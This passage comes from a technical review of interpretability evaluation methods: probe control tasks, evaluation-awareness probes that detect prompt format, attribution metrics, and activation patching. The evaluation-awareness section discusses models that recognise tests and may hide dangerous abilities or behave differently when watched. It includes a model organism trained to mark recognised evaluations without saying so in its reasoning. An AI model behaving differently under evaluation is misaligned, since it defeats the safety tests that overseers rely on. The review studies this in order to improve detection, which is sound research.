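| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Prompting is the worst of the three probes by selectivity, with 19.8 points against 24.4 and 40.8. It ranks best when the probes are tested on an untrained network, because there it barely beats the 12.58% for always giving the most common tag and so seems to learn little without help from the model. Li and colleagues trace the conflict to an assumption behind control tasks, that a score on random labels is due to the probe alone. The score also depends on the network, since prompting's score on random labels fell from 74.48% to 7.66% when they randomised GPT-2.

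Selectivity is still useful despite this objection, but the objection limits what it can show. To memorise a word's tag, a probe must identify the word, which is easier from some activations than from others. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the activations, and it works best for comparing ordinary probes on the same activations. Comparisons with a prompting probe are harder to interpret, because its artificial vectors act through the whole network and can use the network's trained mechanisms for memorising.

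The two studies also use "random" for very different networks. Hewitt and Liang's untrained network keeps ELMo's trained word vectors, and a linear probe on it reached 96.3% accuracy. Li and colleagues reset GPT-2's parameters, and their linear probe scored 38.8%. The data and training differed too, but a random network's score means little unless the researchers state which parts they randomised.

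### Probes against classifiers that only read the text

Control tasks of this kind suit labels for single words. Belinkov notes that it's less clear how to apply them to whole sentences, which rarely recur and so have no usual label for a probe to memorise. For properties of longer texts, training a simple classifier on the words alone is a more direct check.

In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built probes for four concepts, including ambition. A language model wrote pairs of short texts with similar structure, one expressing the concept and one not. In one pair, the first speaker aims to reach a million followers, while the second needs the followers to see something. On Llama-3-8B, a probe on the last token's activation at the final layer reached 92% accuracy. A probe on the average of the input-layer vectors reached 87%, although these vectors contain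 no context and averaging them removes word order. Guessing scores 50%, so the second probe achieved 88% of the first probe's improvement over guessing.

Abdelwahab and colleagues also shuffled the training labels, and accuracy on the true test labels fell to about 50%. They take this as evidence that the probe does not learn the concept by itself. But the check can't detect reliance on vocabulary, because a classifier that only counts words would also fall to 50% after training on shuffled labels. With Hewitt and Liang's random tags, by contrast, each word keeps its tag, so a probe that memorises words still does well.

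Their better argument used 50 three-paragraph stories in which ambition appears only in the sentences between paragraphs. The last-token probe's output rose and fell with the concept, but a running average of all the activations so far did not, because the unrelated words diluted it. This rules out an average over the whole story as the explanation, but a word-counting classifier applied to one sentence at a time could still produce the same result.

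Vocabulary explains less of the result in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (Raimondi and Gabbrielli, 2026). The paper probed four models for a question's level in Bloom's taxonomy, a teachers' scale running from remembering facts to creating something new. Many questions can be classified by their words alone, because "define" suggests remembering and "design" suggests creating. A classifier based on word frequencies, with extra weight for rarer words, scored 73% on the six balanced levels, where guessing scores 16.7%. The probes reached about 90%, making about 63% fewer errors than the word classifier. Question length did not differ significantly between levels. The most common confusion between distant levels was between applying and creating, probably because both kinds of question tend to be phrased as commands, so wording still has some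 influence.

Another way to separate a property from its vocabulary is to test on items whose vocabulary suggests the wrong answer, as HANS does for inference. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) probed for three properties of a user's request: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes anything in the outside world. A prediction counts as correct only if all three answers are right, so guessing scores 12.5%. On 920 ordinary requests, the Llama 3.1 8B probes scored 94.02%, and three text classifiers scored between 83.26% and 85.98%.

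They then tested 220 requests with misleading wording. One states that a report called "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests looking up live data, but the answer is in the request. The probes scored 60.45% on these requests, compared with 35.91% to 38.64% for the text classifiers, so their lead over the best text classifier grew from 8 points to 22. Three other models gave similar results. The probes pick up something that these classifiers miss, but their accuracy also fell by 34 points, so much of their ordinary accuracy depended on cues that the misleading requests reverse.

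A fine-tuned language model given the same text is a harder baseline than any of these text classifiers. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) includes several such models. Its labels use three levels to record how strongly a speaker stressed each word of an audiobook. Giving every word the most common label overall scores 48.0%, and giving each word its own most common label scores 62.0%. The best linear probe on any text model reached 66.9%. A classifier that used no language model, and took in whole sentences with each word represented only by a random vector, reached 66.6%. Fine-tuned language models reached 68.8%.

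The probe therefore has no advantage as a way of predicting stress from text. The claim that the activations contain contextual information about stress still holds, because it depends on a different comparison, between the context-free input layer and later layers. On Qwen3.8 27B, the same linear probe scored 62.9% on the input layer and 66.7% on the best later layer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also took words that are stressed in some sentences and not in others, and measured how well the probe separated the two cases for each word. Word identity can't help in this test, because the word is the same in both cases. The probe scored 0.69 and its input-layer version 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

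### Controlling for position

The same design works for cues other than vocabulary. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) studied models that write out reasoning steps before they answer. They copied the activation at each reasoning token into a run where the model had to answer at once, and labelled the activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly. Linear probes learned to predict this label on 25 tasks for each of two models.

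Copies from early positions succeed more often than copies from late ones, so a probe might score well just by estimating an activation's position in the reasoning. To test this, Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two kinds of control probe. For the first, they gave all activations at the same position one random label, just as Hewitt and Liang gave each word one random tag. For the second, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between activations and labels.

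Each probe's score is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen recovering activation above a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing scores 0.5. The real probes averaged 0.84 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 on Qwen 2.5 7B. With labels shuffled within positions, the averages fell to 0.55 and 0.53, and all 50 real probes beat their shuffled versions. One Qwen probe, on a task about judging causes, scored 0.52, which was 0.021 below its control with one random label per position.

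Position therefore explains little of these scores, but other cues might still matter. For example, an activation at a token that states the answer could be easy to recognise and also likely to produce the right answer when copied. Each control removes one cue, such as position, vocabulary or prompt format, and researchers have to suspect a cue before they can control for it.

### Decodable is not the same as used

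If a probe passes all these controls, the property is easy to extract, but the model may still not use it. In an experiment Belinkov describes, Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations.

Removing a property from the activations is a more direct test. Elazar and colleagues trained a linear probe, deleted the direction it relied on, and repeated this to remove the property. They then measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. Removing properties that probes detected with high accuracy did not always cause a large drop. But in an earlier experiment, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a language model's activations, and the model became better at matching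 verbs to their subjects.

Such experiments need a measure of success that is independent of the probe. Raimondi and Gabbrielli added a direction associated with "create" questions to a model's activations, and the level predicted by their probe rose by 1 to 1.5 steps on average. The probe was trained on the same kind of activations, so a rise was almost guaranteed, and they accept that it is not sufficient evidence of a causal effect. In the examples of generated text they looked at, moderate changes in early layers sometimes produced more analytical wording, but stronger changes, or changes in later layers, often produced repeated words, even while the probe still predicted a higher level.

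## Evaluation-awareness probes that detect prompt format

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in ordinary use, or "deployment". A model that recognises a test might hide a dangerous ability or act more cautiously than usual. Evaluation awareness is hard to measure because asking a model whether a conversation is a test strongly hints that it is. Probes seem to avoid this problem because they read the model's activations without asking it anything. The usual claim is that if a linear probe can separate test prompts from users' prompts, the model itself distinguishes evaluation from deployment.

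### The original evidence

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They built their preferred probe from 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", as follows:

1. Run the model on each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" filled in and once with "No".
2. Record the activation at the answer each time.
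3. Subtract the average activation for "No" from the average for "Yes". The difference is a direction in activation space.
4. Score any new prompt by how far its activations point along that direction, on average over its tokens.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the probe on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half from tests and half from deployment. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for a count of special characters, and 0.517 for random directions. The researchers concluded that the probe detects meaningful features of evaluation rather than spurious correlations, and that the model internally represents the difference between tests and deployment. But they also noticed that prompts the probe classed as tests often had more structure or formatting, and that it mistook some users' maths questions for tests.

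In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Each model's score was the distance of its AUROC from 0.5 at its best layer. They report that the score rises with model size along a power law, which they propose using to forecast the behaviour of larger models. They left out the Qwen family, whose scores did not rise with size. In a side experiment, one model's score was substantially higher with its default chat template, the markup around each message, than with two alternatives, which already suggested that format matters.

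### Crossing context and format

Benchmark items differ from users' messages in layout as well as purpose. Many have four lettered options, for example, which people rarely type into a chatbot. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two by collecting prompts for every combination of context and format, much as the table for HANS crossed word overlap with implication:

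- **Evaluation, benchmark format:** items from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three sets of exam-style questions.
- **Evaluation, casual format:** the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations.
- **Deployment, casual format:** users' first messages to a chatbot, from a collection called ShareGPT.
- **Deployment, benchmark format:** ShareGPT messages that another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

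The benchmark items had a median length of 248 characters and the users' messages 113, so Devbunova sampled messages to match the benchmark items' lengths, leaving 1,076 prompts of each kind. Devbunova did not length-match the other two sets, and the dialogue openings are shorter.

DeepSeek had also filled in answers in some of its rewrites. Before Devbunova removed these answers, a probe trained in the standard way labelled 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation. Afterwards it labelled 94% to 95% as evaluation, so the leaked answers had been hiding part of the effect. This may be because the probe reads the last token, and real benchmark items don't end with an answer.

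The studied model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Devbunova trained probes at ten layers from 8 to 31. The standard probe learned to separate benchmark items from users' messages. The paired probe learned from all four kinds of prompt. At layer 24, they labelled the following shares as evaluation:

| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe (%) | Paired probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark items | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8 | 98.5 |
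| Dialogue openings | Evaluation | Casual | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Users' messages | Deployment | Casual | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rewritten users' messages | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe's predictions match the prompt format in every row, and results at other layers were almost the same. Formal language does not explain this, because when DeepSeek rewrote the users' messages in an academic tone but without a benchmark template, the probe labelled about 0% of them as evaluation.

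Ordinary cross-validation could not have revealed the problem. It splits the data into, say, five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, which detects whether a probe has memorised individual prompts. But all five parts contain the same two kinds of prompt, so format predicts the label as well in the test part as in the training parts. The standard probe's figures work out to an accuracy of 99.4% on equal numbers of benchmark items and users' messages, 51% on equal numbers of all four kinds of prompt, and less than 3% on the two kinds where format and context disagree.

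Devbunova claims only that probes trained on the standard contrast fail to isolate evaluation awareness, not that models lack it. The labels record where a prompt came from, not what the model took it for, and a model could reasonably mistake a user's message in a multiple-choice template for a test. The 94.5% therefore shows that the probe does not track a prompt's origin, but the probe might still track whether the prompt looks like a test to the model.

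Nguyen and colleagues also preferred a different probe from Devbunova's standard one. Their "Yes" and "No" prompts had the same format, so format could not have shaped the direction in the same way. The problem in their study is the test set, which compares multiple-choice questions about testing with real users' requests. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, separated these two groups with a classifier trained on word counts alone, which reached an AUROC of 0.993 on prompts outside its training data. Unlike the probe, this classifier learned from labelled examples from the test set, so its higher score doesn't make it the better method. But the result shows that length and special characters were weak baselines, and that a classifier can score highly on this test set without any information about evaluation beyond the wording.

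### What the paired probe may have learned

The paired probe may not fix the problem, because all its casual evaluation prompts come from one dataset. That dataset, *MuTual* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2020), is built from two-person conversations in English listening exams for Chinese students. Devbunova used only the first turn of each conversation and the answer options come later, so an opening line such as "Ma'am, you forgot your phone" contains no sign that it belongs to a test. In the published examples, however, each turn starts with "M:" or "F:" to mark the speaker, and these labels would be an obvious cue if Devbunova's prompts kept them.

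The paired probe might therefore detect MuTual rather than evaluation. This is an inference that Devbunova's experiments neither confirm nor rule out. The rewritten messages have a similar weakness, because one language model produced them all from a few templates. Testing on a held-out 20% of the prompts, as Devbunova did, cannot reveal either problem, for the same reason that cross-validation could not.

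A better check would hold out whole datasets. Researchers could train the paired probe as before, then test it on casual evaluation prompts from other dialogue tests and on benchmark-style user requests from other writers. A probe that had learned only the style of MuTual would fail on the new dialogues. Devbunova ran a similar experiment on 920 harmful requests from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench, and the paired probe labelled none of them as evaluation. We would expect this result if the probe had learned to recognise MuTual, but it isn't decisive, because a harmful request from a benchmark can look just like one from a malicious user.

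There is some evidence of a signal beyond format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) reused Devbunova's prompts and first asked models directly whether each was a test. The best AUROC in 32 runs was 0.622, and some models that had done well on ordinary transcripts fell to about chance. The researchers then built probes for ten Gemma models from a separate set of contrasting prompts, as Nguyen and colleagues had. These probes could not learn MuTual's style in training, yet they reached 0.63 to 0.75 at their best layers. But the average over all layers was 0.46 to 0.60, and choosing the best of 25 or more layers on the test data inflates the score.

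Crossing cue and concept is still the right design for probe data, but each combination needs several sources. With only one source each, a probe can learn any grouping of the four combinations by recognising the sources. A control task could measure how easily this happens by training the same probe on a meaningless grouping, with benchmark items and users' messages in one class and dialogue openings and rewritten messages in the other. If it scored nearly as well on this task, the paired probe's high scores would be weak evidence that it detects evaluation.

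### How much depends on the prompt

A probe depends on how the researcher words its training prompts, even when those prompts share a format. Noël wrote six introductions announcing an evaluation and six describing deployment, and placed them before identical task text. Each of the 36 pairings gave one direction. Noël scored each direction on the same 400 prompts that Nguyen and colleagues used, by its distance from 0.5 at the best layer. The table shows three pairings for four sizes of Qwen2.5. All three use the same evaluation introduction, about a supervised trial, and differ only in the deployment introduction.

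| Deployment text | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model serving an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would report that awareness grows with model size if they chose the first text, but that it shrinks if they chose the third. Over all 36 pairings, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. With only four models, these trends could be noise, but they correlated at 0.78 when Noël computed them separately on two halves of the test prompts. The trends therefore depend largely on the wording.

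Differences between the models account for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. More important is that different wordings rank the models differently, an interaction 13.4 times as large as the one between models and test items. Noël measures how reliably a design ranks models by

Eρ² = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘw/k + σ²ₘᵢ/n + σ²ᵣ/kn)

where σ²ₘ is the variance between models, σ²ₘw and σ²ₘᵢ are the interactions of model with wording and with test items, σ²ᵣ is the remainder, k is the number of wordings and n the number of blocks of test items. A perfectly reliable ranking scores 1. The usual design, with one wording, scores 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise this only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. Noël estimates that a conventional standard of 0.80 takes about nine wordings if models differ as much as published scores imply. With the differences actually measured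 here, no number is enough.

These figures come from one small family of models and a deliberately varied set of wordings. In two other families, the models accounted for 3.2% (Qwen3) and 13.1% (OLMo-2) of the variance, and some correlations were again positive and others negative.

Noël also adapted Hewitt and Liang's control task to directions of this kind. The original direction averages the difference between "Yes" and "No" activations for each question. The control flips the sign of each difference at random, which keeps the questions and the method but destroys the direction's meaning. For four Qwen2.5 models and two prompt formats, the meaningless directions scored 70% to 116% of the published values. For the 7B model, the published score was 0.190, and the meaningless directions averaged 0.220 and 0.203 under the two formats. No model scored two standard deviations above its control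 under both formats. The meaningless directions score this well because the two groups of test prompts differ in many ways, and the measure ignores the sign and takes the best layer.

Those published values come from Manek (2026), *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, whose findings on model size conflict with those of Chaudhary and colleagues. Manek found that AUROC fell from 0.756 to 0.586 between the smallest and largest Gemma 2 models, and went up and down with size in Qwen 2.5. Since the choice of wording can produce either trend in the same models, the disagreement may not reflect anything about the models. The trend that Chaudhary and colleagues reported held up after a correction for the advantage of picking the best layer, which lowered the correlation from 0.600 to 0.561. But Noël did not run the random-sign control, which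 is a harder test, on their 15 models.

### Labels for what the model recognised

Training a probe on matched prompts does not rule out format detection if the two classes in the test set come from different sources. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes from 16 pairs of prompts that differ in whether the model is talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. The probe at the best layer scored above 0.7 in all six models, but the test compared real users' prompts with items from an honesty benchmark, so wording or format could explain the result.

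In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) labelled each prompt individually instead of by its source. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put § in its answer when it recognises an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. Telling the model that it was not under evaluation cut the sign's frequency to below 1%, which suggests that the sign depends on what the model believes. They built ten linear probes on the original model to predict the sign. The best had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four datasets, and the four that used contrasting prompts had medians of 0.45 to 0.56.

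One of those four probes scored 0.931 on a set of reasoning puzzles. The puzzles all begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. On the other three datasets, the same probe scored between 0.44 and 0.50. The sign is also an imperfect label, because it appeared on nearly all MMLU questions but only 5% of HarmBench requests. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether probes can detect that a model has recognised an exam-style question.

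## Input highlights that score well without explaining the prediction

Feature (or input) attributions are scores for how much each word or pixel mattered to a prediction. Researchers usually display them as highlighted text or as a heat map over a picture, called a saliency map. Different methods often produce conflicting scores for the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Researchers have no set of correct attributions to check these scores against, so they change the input and measure how the prediction responds.

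Let f(x) be the model's confidence in its prediction for an input x, and let e be the highlighted words. The two ERASER scores are then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without e)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(e alone)

Good highlights have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. For images, the deletion score replaces pixels one after another, from the most to the least important, and adds up the outputs along the way:

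deletion = Σᵢ f(x with the top i pixels replaced)

A low total is good, because replacing the right pixels first makes the output fall early. The insertion score starts from a fully replaced image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high total is good.

The completeness property involves no deletion. In symbols, with φᵢ for the attributions and x′ for the neutral input, it requires

Σᵢ φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

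Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, satisfies this rule. It averages the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature, along a straight line from x′ to x:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Suppose a classifier gives the review "superb film" a 0.9 probability of being positive, gives a blank text 0.5, and responds only to "superb". All three attributions below satisfy completeness, but two of them give the credit to "film".

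| Credit to "superb" | Credit to "film" | Sum | Fall in confidence after deleting the top word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| −0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Comprehensiveness picks out the right attribution here, but it has trivial strategies of its own.

### Maps that survive scrambling the model

People often judge saliency maps by eye, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed why this is risky. An edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in a picture, uses no model or training data, yet its output closely resembles some methods' saliency maps. The edges also tend to outline the object that the model names, so they seem to explain the prediction.

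Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test for maps that mostly copy the input:

1. Compute the saliency map for the trained network.
2. Replace the network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down.
3. Compute the map again at each stage and compare it with the original.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, in 17 stages. The plain gradient maps changed, and so did the maps from GradCAM, which uses the last convolutional layer. Guided BackProp, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map even when every weight was random. A second test retrained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided BackProp still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, although the labels were unrelated to the digits.

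Integrated Gradients seems to fail the test if researchers compare absolute values but pass if they compare signed ones. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages because the method multiplies by the pixel values. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the prediction, lost their relation to the original almost at once.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two further objections. First, the test gives a high score to any map that changes, so a method that outputs fresh random noise each time scores almost perfectly. Second, randomising only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, the upper layers can't either, so an accurate map should give that patch little credit before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues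 also found that Guided BackProp clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients on a test that blurs parts of the image and measures the effect on the output.

The objection about intact layers is much weaker once every weight is random, and Guided BackProp's maps hardly changed even then. Failing the test at that stage is good evidence that a map contains little information about what the model learned, but passing is weak evidence of anything because noise passes too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) therefore claims too much by treating low similarity after randomisation as a sign that its maps show what its model uses.

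### Optimising the score

Anyone who can run the model can compute comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and so can search for the highlights that score best. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, did this for a classifier of film-review sentences. They searched for the word ranking that maximised the difference between the two scores, each averaged over removing or restoring the top 0, 1, 2 and more words. Their search tries each word in first place, keeps the 100 best partial rankings, tries each remaining word in second place, and so on.

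The table compares the result with four existing methods. LIME fits a linear model to the outputs for altered versions of the sentence, and SHAP averages a word's effect over many combinations of the other words. The last column rescales the difference so that the random ranking is 0% and the search is 100%.

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
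| Search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 | 100% |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 | 90% |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 | 80% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 | 67% |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 | 30% |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 | 0% |

The random ranking is the natural baseline here. It shows that two thirds of the gradient's comprehensiveness of 0.327 comes from deleting words, regardless of which ones. Random rankings can also expose a bad measure. On one of the other measures that Zhou and Shah tried, the random ranking scored 0.599 and the best real method scored 0.521.

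Zhou and Shah argue that the optimised rankings are not trivial, and recommend using them. The search also did well on a score it had not optimised. Deleting words in its order changed the prediction after an average of 25.2% of the words, compared with 28.1% for LIME. Zhou and Shah then trained models on data where planted words alone determined the label, so the correct highlights were known. The search could not optimise this test directly, because it used only the model's outputs and not the correct highlights. Both the search and LIME found single planted words perfectly. When Zhou and Shah planted whole sentences for both labels, the search found 67% of the words and LIME found 72%. For an ordinary model, then, optimising the score seems to give reasonable highlights, as well as an approximate upper limit on the score.

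Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised the scores by changing the model, not the highlights. A review with words missing looks different from a complete one, so they trained a classifier to distinguish complete reviews, highlighted words alone, and the words left after removing the highlights. The new system still sends complete reviews to the original model, but it reports full confidence in the original prediction for highlighted words alone and zero confidence for the leftover words. If the model's confidence is 0.7 for a complete review and 0.4 for the leftover words, comprehensiveness is 0.3. Reporting zero for the leftover words raises it to 0.7.

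On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of highlights based on the model's attention weights from 0.18 to 0.89, while the model's prediction score stayed at 92.4. The average gain in comprehensiveness was 0.59 on film reviews and 0.63 on a set of yes/no questions. Sufficiency improved by only 0.05 and 0.20, respectively, partly because the model was already confident when given only the highlighted words. Random highlights reached a comprehensiveness of 0.65 on film reviews, well above the 0.38 that the best real method achieved with the original model.

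Scoring random highlights on the same altered model corrects for much of this, but not all of it. The attention highlights beat random ones by 0.17 before the model was altered and by 0.24 afterward, although the highlights were the same. Unaltered models can have a milder version of this problem because they weren't trained on texts with missing words, so their confidence on such texts may be unreliable.

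### How the replacement value picks the winner

An image can't lack a pixel, so computing a deletion score means replacing each deleted pixel with something, such as black, grey or noise. Papers on attribution call this replacement value, which becomes part of the input, a "baseline". This is different from a comparison baseline, which is a score to beat. Researchers who ablate parts of circuits also have to choose what to replace them with.

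The choice can determine which method scores higher, even for a model with two pixels. Let f(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₂, with x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.9, so the output is 3.0. The plain gradient ranks pixels by their coefficients, 3 and 2, so pixel 1 comes first. Gradient × input ranks them by their contributions to the output, 1.2 and 1.8, so pixel 2 comes first.

| Replacement | Output after replacing pixel 1 | Output after replacing pixel 2 | Better deletion score |
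|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 1.8 | 1.2 | Gradient × input |
| The same pixel, darker by 0.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 | Gradient |

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for every linear model, replacing pixels with black favours gradient × input, along with Integrated Gradients and two other methods that give the same ranking there. It also states that adding random noise between 0 and 1 favours the plain gradient. That proof seems to have a sign error, because such noise brightens pixels by 0.5 on average, so changing the pixel with the largest coefficient first raises the output the most. The general point that the choice of baseline favours particular methods still holds, as the darkened pixel shows.

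They also tested real classifiers. They scored 14,000 saliency maps for ResNet50, a standard image classifier, using 11 replacement values that included black, random colours, several kinds of noise and shuffled pixels, and 6,000 maps for a vision transformer using nine values. On both models, the ranking of attribution methods by deletion score changed greatly with the replacement value.

Insertion gave a much steadier ranking on ResNet50, but it did so by rewarding methods that quickly make an unfamiliar image look normal to the model. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of replacement pixels, so about 80% of its score came from images unlike anything in the training data. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, a remedy other researchers had proposed, did not stabilise the ranking.

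Picard and colleagues want a replacement for deleted pixels that removes information and keeps the image ordinary, but none of the standard ones did both. ResNet50 confidently assigned classes to several images that contained nothing but the replacement. Filling the hole with a generated background doesn't solve the problem, because if a model recognises huskies by the snow around them, the generator replaces that snow with more snow and removes no information. Picard and colleagues propose computing a separate image for each model that brings the activations before its last layer close to zero. This gave a better trade-off on their measures, but it doesn't show which ranking of the methods is right. A ranking that holds under several replacement values is more credible than one tested only with black.

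### Retraining, and highlights that encode the answer

Retraining removes the objection that the model was never trained on damaged inputs. ROAR (remove and retrain) deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new model on the results, and measures how far accuracy falls. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work with ROAR in which many gradient-based methods were often no better than random rankings. Hsia and colleagues object that retraining produces a different model from the one to be explained.

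Retraining also fails when the choice of highlights encodes the label. Jethani and colleagues showed this with L2X, a method that trains a selector to pick pixels together with a predictor that receives only those pixels. On images of handwritten digits, the pair reached 96.0% accuracy with one pixel per image. The value of a single pixel cannot distinguish ten digits, but the selector can recognise the digit itself and signal it to the predictor through which of the 784 positions it picks.

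The same trick works with two words. Suppose four reviews are equally common, and the selector keeps the first word of every positive review and the second word of every negative one.

| Review | Label | Word kept |
|---|---|---|
| very good | Positive | very |
| very bad | Negative | bad |
| not good | Negative | good |
| not bad | Positive | not |

A predictor that knows each word's position gets every label right. But each word occurs in one positive and one negative review, so no word predicts anything by itself, and the table even offers "good" as the reason for a negative label. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, say that an explanation encodes the label if the choice of words adds information about the label beyond the words themselves. For a selection v with the words a, this means

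P(label | words in v are a, selector chose v) ≠ P(label | words in v are a)

For "very" and a positive label, the left side is 1 and the right side is 1/2.

A new model trained on the kept words would learn the code and also score 100%. ROAR would catch this selector, because the position of the gap reveals the label and accuracy doesn't fall. But it misses another kind of encoding. Puli and colleagues wrote reviews that use one adjective for the reviewer's day and another for the film, and then end with either "that is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. If the highlights contain only the adjective that ends up describing the film, deleting it leaves nothing that predicts the opinion, so ROAR gives them a perfect score. Yet the highlights omit the last sentence, which determines which adjective describes the film.

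### Scores that detect encoding

Jethani and colleagues' remedy, EVAL-X, trains a separate evaluator on inputs with about half of the features hidden at random. Because the evaluator isn't trained on the selector's choices, it can't learn to decode them and has to predict from the visible words or pixels. On the two-word reviews, its accuracy would be 50%. On the digits, L2X's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, about the level of guessing.

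EVAL-X does not measure whether the model used the highlighted words. Hsia and colleagues used nothing from a classifier except its predicted label for each film review. They highlighted the ten words in the review most typical of that label in the training data. The evaluator scored 83.7% on these ten words and 92.4% when they highlighted 100, compared with the classifier's 92.5% on full reviews.

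EVAL-X can also score an encoding explanation higher than one that doesn't encode. In an image task that Puli and colleagues built, a patch of colour determines which of two animal pictures sets the label. Highlighting only the relevant animal encodes the colour, while always highlighting the same animal encodes nothing. The EVAL-X score, here the average log-probability of the right label, was −0.41 for the encoding explanation and −0.61 for the constant one (higher is better). REAL-X, a method that Jethani and colleagues designed to avoid encoding, produced the encoding explanation on every image when it could highlight only one patch.

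Puli and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × I(choice; label | highlighted values)

Here I is the average information that the choice of what to highlight adds about the label beyond the highlighted values, and α sets the size of the penalty. In the two-word example, EVAL-X gives the same score, ln(1/2) = −0.69, to the encoding selector and to one that always keeps the first word. With α = 20, the value Puli and colleagues used, the encoding selector drops to about −14.6 and the constant selector stays at −0.69. In the image task, the penalty put the encoding selector (−0.87) below the constant one (−0.61).

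The penalty depends on trained estimators, and when α is large, their errors can give a low score to an explanation that encodes nothing. Some encoding explanations can still score well if α is small. Like EVAL-X, the score measures what the highlights predict, so it doesn't show which words the model used.

Puli and colleagues also applied STRIPE-X to Meta's language model Llama 3. They asked it to judge the reviews with reversible adjectives and select every word it had relied on. The score was −2.78, below the minimum of −0.69 that a selection without encoding should reach. On more than 70% of the reviews, Llama 3 selected the adjective that described the film and left out the last sentence, even though changing that sentence made it select the other adjective.

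## Patching and circuits: recovering an answer without finding the mechanism

Highlighted words show at best which parts of an input mattered, not what the network did with them. Activation patching and circuit analysis change the network's internal state, so researchers use them to support claims about mechanism. Trivial strategies can inflate these methods' scores too, and two of them reach 100% on any network.

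### Two patches that always succeed

Take "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" as the clean prompt and the version in which Mary gives the drink as the corrupted one. Let d be the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". After copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, a researcher computes

recovery = (d_patched − d_corrupted) / (d_clean − d_corrupted)

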